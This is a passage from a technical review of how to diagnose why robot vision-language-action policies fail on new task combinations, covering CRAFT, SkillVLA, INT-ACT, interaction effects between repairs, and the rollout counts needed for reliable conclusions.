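| Skill composition | 25.7% (100.0%) | 12.7% (99.5%) | 13.1% (99.7%) |
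| CRAFT | 84.2% (99.0%) | 64.3% (94.0%) | 72.1% (99.0%) |

CRAFT, their own method, changes the instructions paired with existing demonstrations. Suppose a demonstration shows the robot reaching for the yellow cube, which it will put on the yellow plate. If the new instruction asks for the yellow cube on the green plate, the recorded actions are still correct because the robot should still reach for the yellow cube. If it asks for the green cube instead, the recorded actions are wrong, and no demonstration shows the right ones for that exact image.

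To get around this, CRAFT uses two codes. A skill code represents what the robot should do now, based on the image and the instruction, while a state code represents the scene, based on the image alone. The method takes the skill code from the image with the altered instruction and combines it with the state code from a different demonstration, r, in which the robot really does reach for the green cube. It then trains the skill code to reproduce the actions in r:

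L_change = ‖v(x_r, t; z_state(r), z_skill(altered)) − u_r‖²

Here x_r is a noisy version of the actions in r, t is the stage of noise removal, v is the direction in which the action expert would change the noisy actions, and u_r is the correct direction. This loss falls only if the altered instruction produces a skill code that means "reach for the green cube".

This counterfactual loss leaves the action expert's weights unchanged, but two other losses update them. One is the ordinary loss on the demonstrations, which updates the whole model. The other makes the skill code similar across different examples of the same skill. CRAFT's action expert may therefore have learned something that the fully fine-tuned one had not, so CRAFT does not test the goal encoder alone.

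Removing parts of the training gives better evidence about where the fault lies. With CRAFT's architecture but only the ordinary loss, π0.5 completed 1.9% of the new pairs. Success fell to 0.3% after adding the loss that makes skill codes reusable, even though this loss trains the action expert. Adding altered instructions that change the current step raised success to 14.7%, and also adding those that leave the current step unchanged raised it to 84.2%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the losses that train only the goal side. A cleaner experiment would first train with the other losses, then freeze the action expert and continue with only the counterfactual loss.

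### What the other methods add

The version with a frozen vision-language model is the closest to training only the action side, although it never trained on the failed combinations. For π0.5, it did better on the new pairs than full fine-tuning, and LoRA did better still. All three versions were almost perfect on the demonstrated pairs, so full fine-tuning probably damaged π0.5's ability to use new instructions without hurting its ordinary performance. π0 and GR00T did not show this pattern, and completed at most 3% of the new pairs with any of these methods.

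Counterfactual action guidance, which amplifies the instruction's effect on a trained policy, raised the success rate of the LoRA version of π0.5 from 46.3% to 66.5%. The policy's weights didn't change, so it must already have been able to perform many of the movements it had failed to produce. Guidance helped π0 and GR00T little, so either missing skills or entangled goal encoding could explain their failures.

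In the skill-composition baseline, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on separate picking and placing segments, then gave it the two instructions in turn. All three models did better than with full fine-tuning but still failed in about three-quarters of rollouts or more. One possible explanation is that each cube in the demonstrations starts in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate, so no demonstration carries a cube to another quarter. The data covers the new tasks at the object level but not at the start-state level. CRAFT's results show that the models could still learn to carry the cubes across without seeing it done.

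A harder benchmark adds a button that the robot must press after placing the cube. On it, CRAFT's success on new combinations fell to 62.6% for π0.5, 40.7% for π0 and 31.9% for GR00T, compared with at most 1.1% for full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues chose the best of six saved versions of each model using the same rollouts they report, so these figures may be somewhat too high. They also trained each model only once per method, so their error ranges cover only variation between repeated evaluations.

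The difference was also large on a real robot. With 20 demonstrations of each matching pair, both versions of π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on those pairs. On the other 12 pairs, full fine-tuning succeeded in 9 of 60 trials and CRAFT in 43. In one illustrated trial, the fully fine-tuned robot picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

### Two arms and two kinds of entanglement

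Robots with two arms show that training the goal encoder may not be enough even when each arm has the skill it needs. Zhai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVLA*, distinguish two faults that can prevent such a robot from combining familiar movements:

- **Action entanglement:** the action module produces the movements of both arms as one vector and learns which left-arm movements usually accompany which right-arm movements.
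- **Latent entanglement:** the vision-language model passes the action module a single code for both arms, so a new pair of tasks produces a code unlike any in training.

They trained a real robot on three skills for each arm, with 50 demonstrations per skill, while the other arm stayed still. They then tested it using both arms at once, in all nine pairings of skills, with ten trials of each.

| Model | Single-arm skills | New pairings |
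|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 70% | 0% |
| TwinVLA | 67% | 4% |
| SkillVLA | 78% | 51% |

If π0.5's arms had worked independently at their single-arm success rates, the robot would have completed about 58% of the new pairings. Instead, it often moved one arm while the other stayed idle, as in the demonstrations. The same calculation for SkillVLA gives about 61%, so its actual success rate of 51% suggests it lost little by using both arms together.

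In SkillVLA, a frozen vision-language model writes a separate instruction for each arm. Each arm has its own fine-tuned vision-language model and action expert. The two action experts can exchange information, but a learned gate blocks this exchange when the arms don't need to cooperate. TwinVLA also has a separate stream for each arm but always lets the streams exchange information, which may explain why it rarely combined the skills.

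These results don't show which kind of entanglement caused π0.5's failures, because SkillVLA removes both at once. Partial retraining could help tell them apart. If the fault is latent entanglement, training π0.5's goal side on a few two-armed examples should raise its success rate early on. If the fault is action entanglement, there may be no goal code that moves both arms at once, and success should level off near zero with goal-side training. In that case, the pairing is a missing skill by the definition used here, even though each arm can do its own part.

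Separating the arms completely would hurt performance on tasks that require cooperation. On three of these tasks, including lifting a ball with both hands, SkillVLA succeeded in 48% of trials, about the same as π0.5's 47%. Without the exchange between its action experts, SkillVLA's success rate was only 17%.

Zhai and colleagues also measured how quickly the models learned new two-armed tasks after training on single-arm data. On a bag-lifting task, SkillVLA succeeded in 20% of trials before training on any two-armed demonstrations and was close to its best performance after five. π0.5, trained on the same single-arm data, was still far from its best after 30. An experimenter who saw only π0.5's slow progress might have concluded that it lacked the movements, when it may have learned them in a form that it couldn't reuse.

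## Combining the tests when they disagree

The six tests measure different things, so they often point to different causes for the same failure. The table gives the result to expect from each test if the failure has only one cause.

| Test | Missing skill | Encoding failure | Commonest false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the training data | No examples of the behaviour from similar starting states | Many such examples | Assuming that the agent learned whatever the data contains |
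| Scoring attempts and completions | Right target, task unfinished | Wrong target, task finished | Crediting the instruction when the scene offers only one target |
| Supplying subgoals | The chain keeps breaking at the same leg | The chain succeeds | Blaming the agent for badly chosen subgoals |
| Replacing the embedding | Every candidate fails, although the same search recovers familiar goals | A candidate succeeds, even in new layouts | Mistaking a replayed movement for a skill |
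| Probing the embedding | The probe reads the goal, even in new combinations | The probe fails on new combinations | Assuming that the policy uses what the probe can read |
| Retraining one side | Goal-side training levels off early | Goal-side training works after a few examples | Taking slow progress over many examples for the recovery of an old skill |

A success with a permitted embedding is stronger evidence than an audit that found no examples. A failed chain or search proves little. Audits and probes are the weakest evidence because neither changes what the agent does.

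### Right target or right movement

In INT-ACT, Fang and colleagues found that robots usually reached the right object but then failed the task. The robots in Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement experiment skilfully picked up the wrong object. The two studies differ in almost every relevant respect.

| | INT-ACT | Target replacement in LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two versions of π0, SpatialVLA, Magma, Octo | π0.5, GR00T N1.7, FastWAM, LingBot-VA |
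| Fine-tuning data | BridgeV2 for π0 and SpatialVLA, none for Magma and Octo | LIBERO, which also supplied the test scenes |
| Success on the original tasks | 29% to 68%, but 5% to 8% for Octo | 98% to 100% |
| What was new | Objects, wording or distractors | The choice of a familiar object |
| Other objects to pick up | None in the basic scenes | Five |

Jiang and colleagues' models had almost perfect control in these scenes, so they were unlikely to fail at the movement. The INT-ACT models had few chances to choose a wrong object. They had also learned from recordings of real robots but had to act in a simulator, which may have made their movements worse whatever the goal.

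In INT-ACT, the same policy can seem to lack control in one scene and lack a usable goal encoding in another. In the carrot task, the robots often moved a wrong object when Fang and colleagues combined indirect wording with a toy bunny, but almost never when they used either distractors or indirect wording alone.

Training data probably also explains part of the difference, because the scenes in LIBERO-Object reveal the target. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in LIBERO-Object with random nouns, π0.5 still completed 96.6% of the tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, where the instruction matters more, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 81.5%.

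Wording still affected execution after training on reworded instructions. A version of π0 that Fang and colleagues trained this way reached the right object in 98.6% of episodes with both the usual wording and rare verbs, but its success rate fell from 56.6% with the usual wording to 45.1% with rare verbs.

A cleaner comparison would train the same model on two datasets, one with a single target per scene and one with several, then test both versions on unfamiliar objects and on familiar alternatives. If only the single-target version chose wrong targets, the training data would be the likely cause. If both versions grasped unfamiliar objects badly, varying the targets would not have fixed the movement.

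### One task, different faults

On the same 20 tasks, prompt switching raised π0's success rate to 69% but left OpenVLA-OFT's at zero. The goal-encoding diagnosis therefore applies to π0 on these tasks, not to the tasks in general, and OpenVLA-OFT needs a separate diagnosis.

A rescue may also fail because of how the model produces actions. When Li tried blended text latents on π0-fast, the model tended towards the right task, but its decoder often could not turn the model's output into valid actions.

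The table below shows which tasks four published models completed on the five new LIBERO-Goal pairings that Yang and colleagues tested. At most 1.9% of any model's rollouts fell outside the table's categories.

| Model | Requested task | Trained task with the same object | Trained task with the same destination | No task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 38.1% |
| π0.5 | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
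| π0-FAST | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 33.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 31.3% |

π0 mostly took the wrong object to the right place, while π0.5 took the right object to the wrong place. An engineer would therefore look first at how π0 encodes objects and how π0.5 encodes destinations. The rollouts that completed no task may have another cause. In several that Yang and colleagues watched, the robot failed to grasp the requested object.

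Averages over tasks can hide such differences. π0-FAST's 19.5% average comes almost entirely from putting the cream cheese on the plate, which it did in 88.0% of rollouts. It succeeded in at most 7.3% of rollouts on each of the other four tasks. π0.5 had a much higher average but succeeded at the cream cheese task in only 24.7% of rollouts.

Some difficulties seem to come from the task itself. After CRAFT training, putting the blue cube on the green plate was among the weakest combinations for all three models that Yang and colleagues trained. Because such different models share this weakness, it may come from the layout or the demonstrations. Results for putting the red cube on the green plate differed between models, with π0.5 succeeding in 90.7% of rollouts and GR00T in 30.7%.

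### Chained skills and new starting states

With separate picking and placing instructions chained together, π0.5 completed only 25.7% of the new cube-and-plate pairs. After retraining with CRAFT on the same demonstrations, it completed 84.2%. The first result suggests a missing skill, but the second suggests that the demonstrations already contained what the robot needed.

The chained models were almost perfect on the demonstrated pairs, so they could perform each segment. The rule that switched instructions based on the gripper's state also worked on those pairs. The models had trouble when a familiar segment followed an unfamiliar one. Yang and colleagues counted the first lift of the cube as part of placing, so the robot had practised placing on each plate only from that plate's own quarter of the table. When a button press was added as a third step, chaining succeeded in at most 5.8%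 of rollouts on new combinations.

The placing skill may have existed but not transferred to new starting states. The chained policy would then lack the skill at those states, even though it could place a cube on every plate. Alternatively, seeing a yellow cube in the gripper may have made the robot go to the yellow plate, which would be an entangled encoding. The demonstrations can't separate the two explanations.

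An experimenter could separate the effects of starting position and colour mismatch by starting the green cube in the yellow quarter and testing whether the chained policy can put it on the green plate. If the policy succeeds, the new starting position is not the obstacle, and the colour mismatch between cube and plate probably is. If it fails, the experimenter can try the yellow cube from the green quarter. Success would suggest the position matters more than the colour.

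The existing evidence partly supports both explanations. Yang and colleagues held a camera image fixed and changed the plate named in the instruction. The fully fine-tuned π0.5 predicted largely overlapping movements for all four plates, whereas the CRAFT version's predictions separated by plate. This suggests a problem with goal encoding, but the test used only one image from a placing task and did not involve the chained policy. The CRAFT version could also switch skills halfway through a run, starting from a state it had reached while performing another skill. This shows that the retrained policy could start from such states, but it doesn't show whether the policy could do so before retraining.

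### When the two causes interact

Suppose a kitchen robot has learned to put a sponge in the sink and a spoon in a drawer, but usually fails to put the sponge in the drawer. To repair the goal side, an engineer switches the instruction to "put the spoon in the drawer" once the robot holds the sponge. To repair the action side, the engineer freezes the goal encoder and trains the action module to put the spoon in the drawer from new starting positions. This training uses a familiar goal, so the module can't learn a new response to the failed goal's embedding.

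| | Original action module | Retrained action module |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Switched instruction | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The goal repair alone adds 0.20 and the action repair alone adds 0.10. If the gains simply added up, both repairs together would give 0.40. The difference between the actual result and this sum is the interaction:

0.90 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50

With only the action repair, the robot usually takes the sponge to the sink, so it rarely uses its improved drawer movement. With only the goal repair, it reaches the drawer but catches the sponge on the front edge.

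The total gain is 0.80, and the share due to encoding depends on the order of repair. If the engineer repairs the goal side first, that repair adds 0.20, or 25% of the gain. If the engineer repairs the action side first, the goal repair then raises success from 0.20 to 0.90, which adds 0.70, or 88%. Averaged over the two orders, the goal side contributes 0.45 and the action side 0.35, so the goal side's share is 56%. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It divides the whole gain without favouring either order, but the 56% depends on the convention of weighting both orders equally.

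The size of the interaction also depends on whether success rates are compared by differences or by ratios. If going to the drawer and finishing there were independent steps, their success rates would multiply. The goal repair triples the original success rate and the action repair doubles it, so together they would raise it sixfold, to 0.60. The additive formula would still give an interaction of 0.20, even though each repair would multiply success by the same factor with or without the other.

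A strong interaction does not in itself show that goal and action faults are both present. CRAFT uses two kinds of altered instruction, those that change the current step and those that leave it unchanged, and both train the goal side. When Yang and colleagues added only the second kind, π0.5's success on the new pairs rose by just 0.1 percentage points, but when they added it on top of the first kind, success rose by a further 69.5 points.

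### How many rollouts a diagnosis needs

*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, reports that robot studies typically use 10 to 20 rollouts per condition. Abuelsamen (2026) found in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* that only 70 of 113 papers on dexterous robot hands gave the number of trials behind a reported rate.

For a success rate p from n independent rollouts, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the 95% Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

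[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The next table applies it to the sponge robot with and without the switched instruction. The last column uses Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals for two proportions into an interval for the difference between the proportions.

| Rollouts per condition | Observed 10% | Observed 30% | Gain of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% to 40% | 11% to 60% | −16 to 51 points |
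| 60 | 5% to 20% | 20% to 43% | 6 to 34 points |
| 200 | 7% to 15% | 24% to 37% | 12 to 28 points |

With ten rollouts, the data fit both a harmful switch and a very good one. To choose a sample size in advance, an experimenter can use the approximation

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates and n is the number of rollouts per condition. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. A rise from 10% to 30% needs about 59 rollouts per condition, and a rise from 10% to 20% needs about 196. The approximation is too optimistic for very small samples. With ten rollouts per condition, Fisher's exact test would miss a rise from 10% to 70% about a third of the time.

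Recent guidance gives similar figures. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which used 40 episodes per condition, treats differences below about 25 points as unresolved. *PhAIL* calculates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 matched pairs.

A failed rescue should be interpreted with particular care. *Physical AI* gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the true success rate when all 20 trials succeed. By the same calculation, an embedding that fails all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of 16.8%.

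These figures assume independent rollouts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which one job can affect the next, recommends using the whole run as the statistical unit or allowing for the dependence. Suppose an engineer collects 60 rollouts in six sessions of ten, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then 60/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 32.

Stopping as soon as a result looks favourable makes false positives more likely. Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this problem. *Physical AI* describes one that uses 10 to 50 trials and saves up to 32% of them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports savings of up to 70% over fixed-size tests, and found that graded task progress separates policies faster than success alone. In a diagnosis, though, the grades should separate the choice of target from the quality of the movement, because a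 single progress score could be the same for a robot that drops the sponge at the drawer and one that places it neatly in the sink.

### An order of testing

An engineer can save work by running the easiest tests first and stopping once it is clear what to repair next. The probe comes after the subgoal test because it needs access to the network's activations and rarely establishes the cause.

| Step | Main cost | Stop when |
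|---|---|---|
| Run a familiar goal in the same scene | About 20 rollouts | It fails too, so the scene or set-up needs attention first |
| Audit the training data | Searching the data | A required motion appears nowhere, so the agent needs demonstrations |
| Score attempts and completions | About 60 rollouts | The agent picks the right target but also fails familiar goals that need the same movement, so the movement needs training |
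| Supply subgoals or switch instructions | About 60 matched rollouts | Success reaches the familiar goal's level, so the goal side needs repair |
| Probe the embedding | Recorded activations | The probe has identified a layer to edit, or the fixed list of layers is finished |
| Replace the embedding | A search and 60 fresh rollouts | Success reaches the familiar level, or the search budget runs out |
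| Retrain each side and both | Training runs and 60 to 200 rollouts per version | More rollouts could no longer change the choice of repair |

The engineer should set the thresholds, search budget and sample sizes before seeing any results. In *PhAIL*'s tests, the operator did not know which model was running. Likewise, whoever judges which target the robot went for should not know which condition produced the rollout.

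### The sponge robot, step by step

The engineer decides that a gain below 20 points isn't worth acting on, and plans 60 rollouts per condition, using the same 60 starting layouts for each condition.

In the test kitchen, the robot puts the sponge in the sink in 18 of 20 rollouts, close to its usual rate. It can see and grasp the sponge there, so the engineer moves on to the audit. The training data contains many sponge grasps and drawer placements, but in every placement the robot brings a spoon from the left, and the sponge lies to the right. Neither motion is missing, so the engineer continues, but suspects that the data has a gap in starting states.

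On the failed goal, the robot puts the sponge in the sink in 40 of 60 rollouts, drops it in five, and heads for the drawer in the other 15. The interval for the share that ends in the sink is 54% to 77%, which is strong evidence of an encoding failure. But the robot finishes only six of the 15 drawer attempts, compared with 54 of 60 when it carries the spoon. The movement may also be at fault, so the engineer keeps investigating.

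With the switched instruction, the robot goes to the drawer in 57 rollouts and succeeds in 18. It succeeds only with the switch in 15 of the 60 layouts, and only without it in three. If the switch made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time. The goal encoding therefore accounts for some of the failure, but the robot still succeeds only 30% of the time, far below the 90% for the spoon.

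The engineer then uses a probe to find a layer where the destination is readable, and searches 20 blends of familiar embeddings there. The best blend succeeds in 19 of 60 fresh rollouts, almost the same rate as the switch. The same search recovers the spoon task when the engineer hides its embedding, so the search works. A better embedding might still exist, but the action module is now the more promising place to look.

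Finally, the engineer retrains the action module on spoon placements that start from the right of the drawer. The robot then succeeds in 12 of 60 rollouts with the original instruction and 54 of 60 with the switch, as shown in the two-by-two table. If the four conditions are independent, the interaction of 0.50 has a margin of about ±0.19. The margin would be ±0.46 with ten rollouts per condition and ±0.10 with 200.

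Sixty rollouts per condition are too few to establish which side has the larger credit, because the two credits differ by only 0.10, with a margin of ±0.15. Running 200 rollouts per condition would reduce that margin to about ±0.08, but the engineer doesn't need to, because the robot needs both repairs either way.
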